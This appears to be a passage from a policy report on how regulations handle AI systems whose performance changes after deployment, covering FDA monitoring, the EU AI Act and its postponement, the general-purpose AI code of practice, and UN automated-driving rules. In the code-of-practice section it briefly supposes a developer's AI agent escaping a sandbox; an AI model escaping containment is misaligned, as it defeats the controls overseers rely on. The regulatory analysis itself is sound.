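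On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect declines caused by new patient populations or clinical practices, which the plans do not cover. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request does not require manufacturers or hospitals to monitor anything. Manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow decline that nobody has linked to an injury may not lead to a report.

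### The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and some medical devices. A substantial modification to one of these systems requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system complies with the Act. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A change in a hospital's patients alone is therefore not a substantial modification.

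The monitoring duties are broader. Providers must collect data on performance throughout a system's life and check that it still complies. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. An organisation that uses the system must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. None of these duties requires a fault in the software, so a change in the world can be enough to trigger them.

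These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Systems already on the market when the rules begin generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities are treated separately. A private employer could therefore keep using a 2026 hiring model outside the rules for years after they begin, even as applicants and jobs change. Retraining the model might bring it under the Act, which gives the employer a reason not to retrain it.

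### The code for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the widest trigger of these rules. Companies that sign its safety chapter must justify why the risks of their most capable models are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and update the justification when they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined it.

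Grounds for revising a safety case include a change in how people use the model, a serious incident with a similar model, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. A company may therefore have to revise its safety case even if nobody has changed the model. For example, if one developer's agent escaped from a type of sandbox that a second developer also used, the second developer would have to reconsider its own safety case.

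Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet duties in the AI Act that have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Under the safety chapter, the company is the first to judge whether its grounds for an update are reasonable. The chapter covers only the most capable general-purpose models, so it does not apply to a hospital's sepsis model.

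### UN rules on automated driving

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to enter into force in about a month. However, one of the two instruments, Regulation No. 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the countries concerned as a draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

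The other instrument, a global technical regulation that the United States supported, has no direct force in any country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating the regulation into its national rules, but may give notice that it cannot.

The rules for automated driving come closest in substance to the approach described here. The law firm Sidley calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft UN technical regulation and says it is closely linked to in-service monitoring. Manufacturers would have to report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to report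 specified data from vehicles in use.

The details could still leave a gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to define a reportable performance issue as one that affects driving within the declared operational design domain. If a company declared its domain as certain roads and weather, a shortage of remote agents for a growing fleet might never count as a performance issue, since each car would still drive correctly. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects the first version does not address. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed candidate amendments on 2 October 2026 that include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

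British engineering consultancies have described a more direct solution. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) sets out a regulatory cycle in which the authorities approve the vehicle and its deployment separately, and monitoring in service is used to validate the assumptions in the safety case. Under TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, the manufacturer would write an operating manual with monitoring requirements, and the operator would define its own responsibilities in a "deployment safety case". A limit on cars per remote agent would belong in that document, so the operator might have to revise it if the fleet grew, even if no car had changed.
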